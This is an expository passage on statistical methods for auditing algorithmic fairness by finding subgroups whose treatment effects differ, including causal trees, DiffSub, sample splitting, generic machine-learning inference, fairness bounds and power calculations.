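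Honesty does not solve every problem. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025) studies such trees when the effect is the same for everyone, so that any split reflects only noise. The trees often cut off a tiny group at the edge of the data, such as the few oldest applicants. Moving the cut by one person barely changes the comparison in the middle of the age range, but near the edge it changes the smaller side substantially, so noise has many more chances to produce a large difference there. In a branch with three women and three men, one different decision moves the estimate by 33 percentage points.

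Four times as much data roughly halves the error of an ordinary average. Cattaneo and colleagues prove that the largest error anywhere in a causal tree can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size, even with honest estimation. These large errors occur in tiny branches, which contain so few people that the average error can still be small. However, an auditor who looks for the branch with the most extreme effect is likely to pick a tiny one. The proof covers trees without a minimum branch size. Setting a minimum reduces the noise, but a high minimum can merge groups that really differ.

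QUINT, a tree method described in *A regression tree approach to identifying subgroups with differential treatment effects* (2014), has a more specific aim. It searches for groups whose effects have opposite signs, and weighs the size of the effects against the size of the groups. It would suit an auditor who suspects that a tool favours women in some jobs and men in others.

Yang and colleagues question whether special splitting rules are needed. They prove that if the population consists of groups within which only the treatment changes a person's expected outcome, one of those groups must have the largest effect. An analyst could therefore find the groups with an ordinary tree that predicts outcomes, then compare the effects. In their experiments, this approach identified the group with the largest effect more accurately than the specialized methods did.

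The groups in the hiring pool fit Yang and colleagues' assumption perfectly, but an ordinary tree could still miss them. Overall approval rates do not differ by career gap or by sex, so its splitting criterion would not favor starting with either. The theorem holds if the analyst finds the right groups, but it does not guarantee that an ordinary tree will find them.

### Optimizing a whole rule

A tree chooses its splits one at a time and cannot revise an early one. Xu and Vreeken's method, DiffSub, adjusts all the conditions of a single rule *s* together to maximize:

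$$G_\gamma(s)\,E(s) - \lambda\,C(s)$$

*E*, which Xu and Vreeken call exceptionality, measures how much the outcomes of women and men differ among people who fit the rule. For this, DiffSub uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two outcome distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The divergence has no sign, so a rule for people whom the attribute helps can score as highly as one for people whom it harms.

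*G*, or generality, rewards rules that cover many people of both sexes:

$$G_\gamma(s) = \left(\sqrt{\text{share of women covered} \times \text{share of men covered}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Xu and Vreeken set γ to 0.1. *G* is then 0.93 for a rule that covers half the women and half the men, and 0.63 for one that covers 1% of each, which is a mild penalty for a group fifty times smaller. Their formula for estimating *E* penalizes small groups more strongly, because it divides by the total number of women or men rather than the number in the group.

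*C*, or covariate dependence, measures how much outcomes within the group still depend on other characteristics. It compares the outcomes of women with particular characteristics with those of all women in the group, does the same for men, and adds the two averages. The setting λ determines how much *C* counts against a rule.

A computer cannot easily improve a strict rule in small steps. Moving an age limit from 45 to 45.1 usually changes nobody's membership, so the score stays the same and gives no direction for the next step. DiffSub therefore starts with soft conditions, under which people near a limit are partly members. For a characteristic *x* with limits *a* and *b*, membership is:

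$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-a)/t}+e^{-(b-x)/t}}$$

The temperature *t* sets how soft the limits are. DiffSub lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05 during the search (annealing). Suppose a characteristic is measured in standard deviations and the upper limit is far away. As *t* falls, the membership of someone 0.1 standard deviations above the lower limit rises from 62% to 88%, while that of someone 0.1 below it drops from 38% to 12%.

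DiffSub combines conditions by taking the weighted harmonic mean of their memberships, which is low if any one condition is clearly unmet. With equal weights, memberships of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary mean. A condition whose weight falls to zero drops out of the rule. DiffSub finds one group at a time. To find another, the analyst removes the first group's members and runs the search again.

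### When the difference within a group is causal

DiffSub compares the outcomes of women and men who fit the rule without adjusting for their other characteristics. Xu and Vreeken prove that the difference is causal if *C* is zero, the recorded characteristics account for all confounding, and the group contains both women and men. If the characteristics make no difference to outcomes within the group, comparing women and men who share them gives the same result as comparing all the women and men in the group.

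When the characteristics include mediators, the result is a direct effect. Xu and Vreeken add that setting λ near zero shifts the search towards total effects. This is misleading if the rule itself uses mediators, as with grouping by credit record in the lending example.

They also prove that if the attribute affects outcomes only through the recorded characteristics, no group can have both *C* = 0 and a difference in outcomes. Finding such a group would therefore be evidence of a direct effect.

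The condition *C* = 0 is plausible for some automated decisions. If an insurer sets premiums from a table of age bands and regions, people in the same cell pay the same premium, apart from any difference by sex, so a rule that matches a cell would meet the condition. The condition is much less plausible for wages, because the pay of people aged 45 to 70 with 12 to 14 years of education still depends on their occupation and hours.

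The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. In the hiring example, the effect on applicants with a career gap is −10 points whether or not they hold a professional certificate, so "has a career gap" is an excellent rule. But a certificate raises the approval rate by 80 points, so *C* is large and DiffSub would penalize the rule. The simple difference between women and men in this group is:

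$$-10 + 80 \times (\text{share of women with a certificate} - \text{share of men with one})$$

If equal shares of women and men have certificates, the difference is the correct −10 points, however large *C* is. If 70% of the women and 50% of the men have them, the difference is +6 points, which has the wrong sign. If a certificate raised approval by only 5 points, the same imbalance would change the result by 1 point. So when the condition nearly holds, the simple difference is nearly right, and the auditor can check how far off it might be by comparing the characteristics of the women and men in the group.

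The evidence for a direct effect is weaker. Suppose a lender ignores sex and approves 62% of applicants with long employment and 58% of the others. If 20% of the women and 80% of the men in a group have long employment, the women's approval rate is 58.8% and the men's is 61.2%. *C* is close to zero and the rates differ by 2.4 points, even though sex has no direct effect. To rule out this explanation, the auditor would need a difference larger than the remaining characteristics could produce.

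### How DiffSub performed

Xu and Vreeken first tested DiffSub on simulated data with 2,000 people and five characteristics. A hidden rule based on two of the characteristics defined a group containing 30% of the people. The attribute had an effect of 1 outside this group and 1.5 to 4 inside it. DiffSub recovered the group more accurately than the other methods, and its accuracy improved as the effect grew. A tree designed for randomized trials did well on randomized data but poorly on observational data, and an honest tree did the reverse. Both did poorly when the attribute also influenced the characteristics, as race and sex often do.

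In these simulations, outcomes within the hidden group still depended on the other characteristics, so *C* was not zero there. The simulations show that DiffSub can find a group when its causal condition fails, but they do not test the causal claims. DiffSub also worked well with λ = 0, which removes the penalty on *C*. Xu and Vreeken chose each method's settings by how well it identified the true members of simulated groups, which an auditor with real data could not do.

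They then used IHDP, a benchmark that combines the characteristics of real infants with simulated outcomes, so that the true effect for each child is known. The measure of error is the square root of the average squared difference between the estimated and true effects, which they calculated for the children in DiffSub's group:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| X-learner | 1.19 |
| DiffSub | 1.73 |
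| Causal forest | 2.17 |
| Honest tree | 2.33 |
| DiffSub without the penalty on *C* | 3.77 |

The penalty clearly helped here. But the comparison gives DiffSub an advantage, because it chose the group partly for how well a simple difference should work there. X-learner, which models the outcomes of treated and untreated people separately, still had a lower error. An auditor could therefore use DiffSub to find a rule and another method, such as doubly robust scores, to measure the effect in the group.

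A search for differences can find groups that a search for unusual overall outcomes would miss. Xu and Vreeken give an example from records of COVID-19 patients at two New York hospitals. A standard search for unusual death rates found patients under 74 without coronary artery or cerebrovascular disease, whose death rate was low but similar for men and women. DiffSub found patients who were not Black and had diabetes but no hypertension or cerebrovascular disease. Their overall death rate was unremarkable, but men died much more often than women. Xu and Vreeken treat this difference as a hypothesis for further research, not as an established effect of sex.

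### Searching for disparities instead of effects

Several older tools also produce rules but don't estimate causal effects. FairTest, from 2015, looks for parts of the population in which a sensitive attribute chosen by the auditor is strongly associated with a system's output. This is close to an effect-based search, except that the association may come from confounding. Zhang and Neill's bias scan looks for groups whose risk a model over- or underestimates.

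von Zahn, Hinz and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Locating disparities in machine learning*, developed a tool called Automatic Location of Disparities, which does not need a named attribute. It grows 25 trees on random parts of one half of the data, looking for groups with unusually high or low outcomes. It then tests each group on the other half against everyone outside it, corrects for the number of tests and ranks the results. The trees also choose from random subsets of the characteristics, which helps them find combinations that show no disparity when considered one characteristic at a time.

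One of von Zahn and colleagues' simulations has the same structure as the hiring pool, with race in place of career gaps. Their tool found the affected combinations more often than a bias scan or a single tree did. In the hiring pool, it could report that women with a career gap and men without one are both approved less often than other applicants. The auditor would still have to notice that both findings belong to one pattern, in which the effect of sex reverses depending on whether the applicant has a career gap.

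On the Adult census records, the three highest-ranked groups were all essentially married men, who were 23 percentage points more likely than other people to have high incomes. This disparity does not show how much sex changes anyone's income, or whose income it changes most. This kind of search is more useful when the auditor does not yet know which attribute to study.

### Why nobody can check every group

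There are too many possible rules to test them all, which would avoid the shortcuts of trees and gradual optimization. If an attribute has five values, a rule can allow any of 2<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 31 combinations of them. With nine such attributes there are 31<sup>9</sup> rules, or about 26 trillion. At a million tests a second, checking them all would take about ten months. von Zahn and colleagues give a figure of 38 billion for this case, but that is the number of rules for nine attributes with four values each.

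Short rules are much easier to search. With the same nine attributes, only 11,445 rules set one to three of them to a single value each, such as "works in sales and lives in the north". An auditor who wants only rules this simple can test them all, although many of the groups will be too small to support firm conclusions.

For richer rules, a faster computer does not solve the problem. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is as hard as a problem called agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts a label better than guessing when no available rule predicts it perfectly. Hsu and colleagues show the connection with an equation. Let *g* be the share of people in a group and *c* the share of all people who get a positive decision. Then:

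$$2 \times \text{unfairness} = (1-c)(1-g) + cg - \text{agreement}$$

Unfairness is Kearns and colleagues' score for the group, positive when the group is approved less often than average. Agreement is the share of people who are either in the group and approved or outside it and refused. In the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering, Black women are a quarter of the population and half of all people are approved. Only white men count towards agreement, because they are outside the group and refused. The right side is therefore 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.25 = 0.25, which gives the same unfairness score of 0.125 as before.

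For groups of a given size, the most disadvantaged group is thus the one whose membership best predicts refusal. Computer scientists don't know an efficient way to find the best predictor for all possible data, even among fairly simple rules. Searching for effects is no easier, because it can amount to the same problem. For example, if an employer approves every man, the effect of being a woman in any group depends only on how many of the group's women the employer refuses.

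Assumptions about the data can make the search easier. Hsu and colleagues assume that the characteristics follow a normal distribution, and consider groups made up of people whose weighted sum of characteristics exceeds a threshold. When the threshold is at the average, so that each group contains half the population, their algorithm comes within any chosen margin of the worst group. For a fixed margin, its running time grows at a manageable rate as the number of characteristics increases.

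If the threshold can be anywhere, the problem remains hard even with normally distributed data, and it is also hard to determine whether an unfairly treated group exists at all. Both results assume that a widely studied cryptographic problem is hard to solve. The positive result is of little use for most fairness audits, because race and sex are not normally distributed and an auditor usually wants to find groups much smaller than half the population.

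Practical tools therefore use shortcuts that can miss groups, so an audit that finds no affected group does not prove that none exists. Kearns and colleagues' implementation, for example, relies on linear regression. When von Zahn and colleagues tried it on their simulated data, it found none of the disparities they had built into the data, because those did not follow a linear pattern.

### Similar data can produce different rules

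Recorded characteristics often overlap, and a search may pick the wrong one by chance. Suppose the 2,000 job applications also record whether applicants have children, and the answer matches whether they have a career gap for 90% of applicants. Suppose too that having children does not itself change the effect of sex. In samples of this size, a tree would split on children instead of the career gap about 8% of the time. If the auditor used only half the records to build the tree, this would happen about 16% of the time. With several overlapping characteristics, the chance of picking a wrong one would be higher.

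The first split also determines which people each later split divides, so changing an early split can alter the rest of the tree. Averaging many trees, as a causal forest does, reduces this instability but does not produce a readable rule.

Optimizing the whole rule does not remove the problem. Xu and Vreeken list DiffSub's rules for ten versions of the IHDP benchmark, and all ten are different. The rules have between two and seven conditions, and the most common characteristic appears in only six of them. Some of this variation may be real, because the versions can differ in how outcomes depend on the characteristics. Some conditions would also exclude almost nobody, such as one that requires a standardized characteristic to be above −4.48.

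Different rules can still describe nearly the same people. The three groups of married men in the Adult data have 9,741, 9,842 and 9,878 members. One rule selects husbands, another selects married men, and the third uses both sex and relationship. In the hiring example, the rule about children would cover 90% of the applicants with a career gap. An auditor who used it would find most of the affected people but tell the employer to investigate the wrong characteristic.

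The auditor can check for this by repeating the search on many random samples of the records. If the rules change but keep selecting the same people, the group is stable and only its description is uncertain. The auditor can then report the competing descriptions together. For example, the auditor might report that the effect is concentrated among applicants with career gaps or applicants with children, and that the data do not clearly separate the two.

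## Testing whether a discovered group is real

A search for affected groups almost always finds one, because some group will have the largest estimated effect. Repeating the search on random samples of the records shows whether it keeps selecting the same people, but chance patterns in the records can reappear in the samples. To learn whether the attribute really affects these people differently, an auditor needs either records the search did not use or a calculation that accounts for how many groups the search considered.

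### False alarms and exaggerated effects

Suppose an auditor tests 20 independent groups at the 5% significance level and the attribute affects nobody. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false alarm is:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

Longer lists do worse. Testing all 11,445 short rules from the earlier example would produce about 570 false alarms on average.

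Chance also distorts the estimated size of the effects. Suppose being recorded as a woman lowers the approval rate by 5 points in each of the 20 groups, and each estimate has a standard error of 8 points, which corresponds to roughly 77 women and 77 men per group. On average, the lowest of the 20 estimates is about 15 points too low, so the auditor would report a drop of about 20 points in that group. This exaggeration, called the winner's curse, shrinks when the groups really differ but doesn't disappear. If the true effects vary around their average with a standard deviation of 8 points, the lowest estimate is about 21 points below that average, while the same group's true effect is only about 11 points below it.

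The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups of this size, an estimate has to be 24 points from zero to count as significant, instead of 16. With 11,445 groups, it has to be 37 points. The correction does not fix the winner's curse, and the groups that pass the stricter threshold tend to have the most exaggerated estimates.

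An auditor also has to choose what to compare the effect on a group with. If being recorded as a woman lowered every applicant's score by 10 points, any group would pass a test of whether the effect on it differs from zero, given enough records. To show that the attribute affects a group differently, the auditor has to compare the effect on its members with the effect on everyone else.

### Searching one half and measuring in the other

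Sample splitting, the idea behind honest trees, deals with both problems. The auditor searches for groups in one random half of the records and measures the effect within each group in the other half. The luck that made a group stand out in the first half does not carry over to the second, so the second estimate is right on average. If the auditor takes only one group forward, the second half is used for only one test.

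Splitting the data makes estimates less precise because only half of a group's members are in the second half. This raises the standard error from 8 points to 11.3, so an estimate has to be 22 points from zero to count as significant. That threshold is about as strict as the Bonferroni correction for 20 groups and much less strict than the correction for 11,445, because the number of groups searched no longer matters. Searching only half the records also makes choosing the wrong group more likely.

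The two halves of the data have to be independent. If one recruiter's decisions are in both, that recruiter's habits can create a group in the first half and confirm it in the second. An auditor who wants to know whether the pattern extends to other recruiters can assign each recruiter's decisions to only one half.

### Turning effect scores into tested groups

*Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) builds a procedure on this idea. Unlike the sorted effects method described earlier, which relies on a conventional regression model, the procedure works with any machine learning method, even an inaccurate one. But it requires a randomized treatment, so in the hiring example, an experimenter would have to choose at random whether each application records a woman or a man.

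In the first part of the data, the software learns to give each application a score *S*(*x*), which is its prediction of the conditional average effect. The second part shows how well the scores track the true effects τ(*x*). The measure is a slope:

$$\beta_2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tau(X),\, S(X))}{\mathrm{Var}(S(X))}$$

The slope is 1 if the scores equal the effects. It is 0 if the scores are unrelated to the effects or if the effect is the same for everyone. For example, software might find that career gaps matter but exaggerate how much, scoring applicants with a gap at −20 points and the others at +20. If the true effects are −10 and +10, the slope is 0.5, and halving the scores corrects them. The corrected scores are the "best linear predictor" of the effect.

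Nobody can observe τ(*x*), so the regression uses a value with the same average in its place. When half the applications record a woman, an approved woman counts as 2, an approved man as −2, and anyone refused as 0. The employer approves 50% of women and 60% of men with a career gap, so the average for this group is 0.5 × 50% × 2 − 0.5 × 60% × 2 = −10 points. The slope of these values against the scores estimates β<sub>2</sub>. Because the values are coarse, Chernozhukov and colleagues remove much of the noise by adding predictions of the outcome to the regression.

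They show why this step is needed with a simulated treatment that had no effect on anyone. A random forest trained on 500 of 1,000 records still gave people different scores, as if the treatment helped some and harmed others. Over 1,000 simulations, correcting the scores with the slope reduced their error by an average of 65%. When the treatment's effect varied between people, the correction reduced the error by 18%.

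Next, the auditor sorts the applications in the second part by score, cuts them into groups such as fifths, and compares women with men in each group to get the sorted group effects. The auditor fixed the scores using the first part of the data, so these estimates do not suffer from the winner's curse. A poor score only mixes people with different effects, which makes the fifths look more alike than they would with a better score. The auditor then compares the highest and lowest fifths using a classification analysis like the one described earlier.

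A single split may give a misleading result by chance, or an auditor may try several splits and report only the most striking result. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure over many random splits and report the median estimate, the median p-value, and the medians of the lower and upper confidence limits. A strict guarantee against false alarms would require doubling the median p-value. They advise against doubling it because, in their simulations, the undoubled value already produced false alarms less often than the nominal rate.

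An earlier version of the paper, *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2019), applies the procedure to an immunization programme in Haryana, India. The programme combined small rewards, phone reminders and messages spread by well-connected villagers. On average, it raised the number of children completing their vaccinations by about 3 per village per month. The estimated effect was an increase of 12 in the highest-scoring fifth of villages and a decrease of 8 in the lowest. Villages with little immunization beforehand gained the most.

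Both effects were statistically significant, and together they form a sign reversal. But the analysis included only 103 villages, 25 of them with the programme. Half the villages were used for testing, so each fifth contained about ten villages, two or three of them with the programme. Standard errors based on so few villages are unreliable. The decrease of 8 is also larger than the average of 6.6 completed vaccinations per month in villages without the programme, so it is possible only in places that started well above that average.

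### What a flat result means

If the slope is close to zero and the fifths have similar effects, the attribute may affect everyone equally, or the software may have failed to find the characteristics that matter. Suppose it scored the applicants in the hiring pool by age, and age had nothing to do with career gaps. Half the people in every fifth would then have a gap, and the effects of −10 and +10 points would cancel in each fifth. A flat result therefore doesn't rule out differences that another set of scores might reveal.

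The third possibility is that there are too few records to tell. Chernozhukov and colleagues also studied access to microcredit among 5,551 households in Morocco. They found differences in its effect on borrowing, business output and profit, but no statistically significant ones in its effect on consumption. The estimated effects on consumption in the highest and lowest fifths still differed by 378 dirhams a month, an eighth of average consumption. The 90% confidence interval of −66 to 808 dirhams is more informative here than the lack of statistical significance, because it shows that the data were compatible with both no difference and a very large one.

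They mention other datasets in which dividing people by a characteristic suggested different effects, but their procedure detected none. They conclude that the simple divisions had probably produced spurious findings. That is plausible, although a procedure that holds back part of the data for testing will also miss some real differences.

### One split or many

Repeating the split 100 times means training the software 100 times. In *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, Imai and Li (2023) avoid this with cross-fitting. They divide the data once into, for example, three parts, train the scores on two and measure the group effects in the third. They then rotate the parts so that each is used once for testing, and average the three estimates for each group.

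The difficulty is working out how precise this average is, because each record helps both to train scores and to test them. In their *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized experiments"* (2025), Imai and Li give the variance for *L* parts as:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{estimate from one part}) - \frac{L-1}{L}\,E(\text{variance between the parts})$$

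If the estimate from one part has a standard error of 12 points, its variance is 144. If the variance between the three estimates is 120 on average, the variance of their mean is 144 − (2/3) × 120 = 64, for a standard error of 8 points. If the three estimates were always identical, rotating the parts would not reduce the standard error. The variance between three numbers is hard to estimate, and subtracting a poor estimate of it can make the result negative. Imai and Li therefore limit the amount subtracted, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide.

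They also derive an exact variance for a single split into training and test data. It is slightly smaller than the usual formula gives because the groups have a fixed size, so adding one person to a group removes another. They add two tests, one of whether all the groups have the same effect and one of whether the effects rise in the order the scores predict. If the second test rejects that order, an auditor should not describe the top group as the most affected.

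Imai and Li compared the two approaches in simulations with samples of 100, 500 and 2,500 people. The 95% intervals from 250 repeated splits contained the true group effect nearly 100% of the time. Imai and Li's intervals also contained it more than 95% of the time, but by a smaller margin, and took about a fortieth of the computing time. With large samples, the two kinds of interval were about equally wide when the repeated-split method used its predictions of the outcome.

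In *Reply to*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025) answered comments on their paper with their own simulations. The first tested whether a treatment affected anyone at all, using 1,000 records and a 5% significance level. The methods included a sequential approach proposed by the statistician Stefan Wager, in which the training data grow in stages and each stage has its own test, and cross-fitting that ignores the dependence between the parts.

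| Method | False alarms, one split | Effects detected, one split | False alarms, 100 splits | Effects detected, 100 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds for training, one third for testing | 5.1% | 44.7% | 0.0% | 41.1% |
| Sequential | 4.7% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 64.7% |
| Cross-fitting without correction | 8.4% | 81.0% | 0.8% | 84.3% |

Taking the median over many splits greatly reduced false alarms with little or no loss in detection. The uncorrected method did best, but Chernozhukov and colleagues do not expect this to hold in general. Machine learning easily learns that an effect is zero everywhere, but an audit usually tests whether effects differ between groups, which is harder.

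Their second simulation imitated a researcher who tries five random splits and keeps the largest difference between two groups, when the true difference is zero. Keeping the largest raised Imai and Li's estimate by 0.14 on average, nearly as much as its ordinary standard deviation of 0.15. The median over 100 splits rose by only 0.03, because one set of 100 splits gives much the same median as another. Both methods still raised false alarms less than 2% of the time, so the selection mainly inflated the size of the reported effect. An auditor who uses a single split can prevent this by committing to the random seed before opening the data.

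*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) provides a theory for averaging over many rounds of cross-fitting. This approach uses every record for testing and can use a larger share for training. The theory only requires that the trained model converge as the data grow, even if it doesn't converge to the truth. Fava found more variation in effects this way than with existing methods, both in simulations and in data from an experiment on charitable giving.

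However, Fava shows that ordinary confidence intervals can be too narrow in some cases where the trained model tends towards a constant. This matters for audits because a model of effects tends towards a constant when the attribute affects everyone equally, which is the hypothesis an auditor wants to test. Fava developed a corrected interval for such cases and a measure of whether another researcher with the same data but different splits would get a similar p-value.

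### When nobody has randomized the attribute

All these guarantees assume that a researcher assigned the treatment at random with known probabilities. An experiment with fictitious job applications can meet this condition, but a lender's records can't. The values of 2 and −2 worked in the hiring example because every application had a 50% chance of listing the applicant as a woman. With real records, the auditor has to estimate that probability for each combination of characteristics.

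With observational data, the auditor can replace those values with the doubly robust scores described earlier. The auditor forms the groups and fits the outcome and probability models on one part of the data, then averages the scores by group on another. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe similar work by Semenova and Chernozhukov, which estimates how an effect varies with a few characteristics chosen beforehand. This approach depends on good estimates of the outcomes and probabilities. Imai and Li think their method could be extended to observational data without hidden confounding, but they derive their results for complete randomization.

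In an experiment, bad models produce uninformative groups, but the auditor still measures the effects in those groups correctly. With observational data, bad models can also bias the measurements. Suppose sex has no effect on anyone, and the employer approves 70% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones. Women make up 30% of the older applicants and 70% of the younger ones. In a group with equal numbers of older and younger people, the approval rate is then 56% for women and 64% for men. If neither of the auditor's models picks up the influence of age, the auditor will find an effect of −8 points in both halves of the data.

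Splitting the records does not remove hidden confounding either. In the earlier example, unrecorded recommendations alone produced a sign reversal between applicants with and without a career gap, and this false reversal would appear in both halves. With 1,000 applications in the second half, the 20-point difference between the groups would be about three standard errors from zero, so the reversal would usually pass the test. More records or more splits would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

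Splitting the data also can't correct bias from a mismeasured characteristic, such as work experience calculated from age, or from a hidden cause of both a mediator and the outcome. For these biases, the auditor has to rely on the sensitivity analyses described earlier, applied to the estimates from the second half. Splitting also doesn't show that a group will exist next year or at another employer, since both halves come from the same place and time. A later year's records would be a better test of that.

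### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Some audits start from a list of groups, which makes splitting unnecessary if the correction covers the whole list. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed such a correction for gaps in a model's performance. They define the gap for a group *G* as the average of some measure *L* in the group minus a target θ, such as the average for the whole population:

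$$\epsilon(G) = E[L \mid G] - \theta$$

*L* could be whether the model approves someone or whether it makes a mistake. To "certify" groups, the auditor calculates bounds on ε(*G*) for every group that have a 95% chance of all being correct. The auditor draws bootstrap samples, records the largest error in estimating ε(*G*) across all groups in each sample, and uses the 95th percentile of these errors as the margin.

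Estimates for small groups vary so much that these groups dominate the largest error. Cherian and Candès first reduce their influence by weighting the errors by group size, but this makes the margins for small groups too wide to be useful. Halving a group's size makes its margin four times as wide, whereas an ordinary standard error grows by only 41%. They therefore rescale the errors so that margins grow at the ordinary rate down to a minimum group size, which is 1% of the population in their example. This makes the bounds for the largest groups slightly wider.

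In that example, a model gives a range for each prediction that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The groups are 1,275 intervals of an input that runs from 0 to 5. The method showed with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2.

Because the bounds hold for all the groups at once, an auditor can pick the worst group after seeing the results and still trust its bound. The bounds are therefore also useful for discovery, if the auditor can specify beforehand which groups the search may consider, such as all those defined by rules with up to three conditions.

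### Flagging groups while limiting false flags

A bound that covers every group is often too cautious for finding problems. Cherian and Candès argue that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate, so they control the false discovery rate instead when flagging groups. They applied this to records on 6,781 people from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. They tested 58 groups defined by race, sex and age to flag those whose false positive rate was at least 5 points above average. They set the false discovery rate at 10%, which allows one flag in ten to be false on average.

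The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the best-known way to control this rate. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 58 groups and a 10% rate, the threshold is 0.1/58 ≈ 0.0017 for the smallest p-value, twice that for the second, ten times that for the tenth, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value below its threshold and flags that group and every group ranked before it. The Bonferroni correction would instead use the 0.0017 threshold for all 58 groups.

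Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) prove in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* that, with their test, the procedure controls false flags when the groups do not overlap. Overlap complicates this guarantee because false flags can come in clusters. For example, a chance excess of false positives among Black men under 25 also raises the false positive rate for Black men and for men under 25.

### Empirical likelihood and tolerances

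Drawing thousands of new samples takes time, and the results can depend on how the auditor draws them. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, instead measure how far they would have to reweight the actual records to make a proposed value fit. Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 people in a group, and the auditor wants to know whether the true rate could be 60%. Giving each approved person a weight of 1.2 and each refused person a weight of 0.8 produces a rate of 60%. The test statistic is:

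$$-2\,(50\ln 1.2 + 50\ln 0.8) = 4.08$$

If the true rate were 60%, a value this large would occur about 4% of the time, so the auditor would reject a rate of 60% at the 5% level. In simulations, this method's actual confidence levels were closer to the stated levels than those of bootstrap methods, and it ran several orders of magnitude faster. On the COMPAS data, it flagged Black men under 25 for a high rate of predictions that they would reoffend, and found a below-average rate for white women.

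The paper's "certificate of fairness" is harder to defend. Tang and colleagues issue it when the test fails to reject a gap of zero, which is more likely with less data. If a model approves half of all people but only 35% of a group, a test with 20 members of that group would miss the gap about three times in four, and the model would get a certificate. Cherian and Candès's bounds avoid this problem because a small group gets a wide bound, which shows how large the gap could still be.

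Tang and colleagues' later method tests the gap against a tolerance, the largest gap the auditor considers acceptable, instead of against zero. The auditor calculates a lower confidence bound for the gap and compares it with the tolerance. The table shows approximate results for an observed gap of 15 points and a tolerance of 5.

| Standard error | Lower 95% bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 8.4 points | The gap exceeds the tolerance |
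| 8 points | 1.8 points | There is a gap, but it may be within the tolerance |
| 10 points | 0 | The data do not establish a gap |

This test has a false-positive rate of at most 5% in large samples, and the rate is highest when the true gap equals the tolerance. The paper also offers more sensitive tests for early warnings, where missing a problem may be worse than investigating a false one. These tests produce more false alerts when the true gap is near the tolerance, and the paper's simulations confirm this trade-off. The auditor has to choose the harmful direction in advance, so finding a sign reversal requires a second test in the other direction.

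### Learned groups and causal effects

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure assumes that the data did not determine which groups are on the list. If a search proposes ten rules because they look extreme in the records, their p-values in the same records will be too small. Correcting for ten tests would ignore the thousands of rules that the search rejected. The auditor can run the search on half of the records and test the ten rules on the other half, where a correction for ten tests is enough, or use bounds that cover every rule the search could have chosen.

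In Cherian and Candès's method, the "held-out" records are those not used to train the audited model. Holding them out keeps the model from looking better than it is, but it does not correct for searching those same records for groups. An auditor who searches needs to split the held-out records again, using one part to find groups and the other to test them.

The performance gaps in these methods are also not causal effects. In the hiring pool, comparing each group's approval rate with the average would again reveal nothing. An auditor could replace approval with the doubly robust score as the measure *L* and set the target θ to the average effect in the whole pool. The gaps would then be −10 points for applicants with a career gap and +10 points for the others, and the auditor could use the same bounds and flagging procedures to look for them. Any bias in the models behind the scores would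 carry over to the flags.

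## How large a difference between groups an audit can detect

Testing groups on separate records limits false alarms, but the test can still miss a group that the attribute affects differently. Before starting, an auditor can calculate the smallest difference the test could reliably detect with the available records. For small groups, this is often larger than any difference the auditor expects to find.

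### The cost of comparing two effects

Suppose half of *N* applicants are women, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ among both sexes. The overall effect is the difference between two averages of *N*/2 people each, so its standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

Now suppose the auditor compares the effects in two equal halves of the pool, such as applicants with and without a career gap. This comparison uses four averages of *N*/4 people each:

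$$\sqrt{4\times\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

In the hiring pool of 2,000 applicants, the standard error doubles from about 2.2 points for the overall effect to about 4.5 points for the difference between the halves.

A test's power is its chance of finding a real effect. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the other 0.84 makes it pass that threshold four times in five. With 2,000 applicants, 2.8 standard errors is about 6 points for the overall effect and about 12.5 points for the difference between the halves.

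Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, adds that the difference is often smaller than the overall effect. If the effect is 15 points in one half and 25 in the other, the overall effect is 20 points and the difference is 10. The difference is half as large and has twice the standard error, so the ratio of the estimate to its standard error is a quarter as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting the difference takes 4² = 16 times as many people. A study with 80% power for the overall effect has 10% power for this difference, and estimates of the difference that reach significance are more than three times too large on average, an exaggeration known as the winner's curse.

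The factor of 16 depends on the pattern of effects. With effects of 10 and 30 points, it falls to 4, and with effects of 0 and 40 points, the difference between the groups is as easy to detect as the overall effect. In the hiring pool, the effects of −10 and +10 points cancel, so no sample is large enough to find an overall effect, but the 20-point difference is 4.5 standard errors from zero. The factor is largest when an attribute harms nearly everyone and harms some people slightly more than others.

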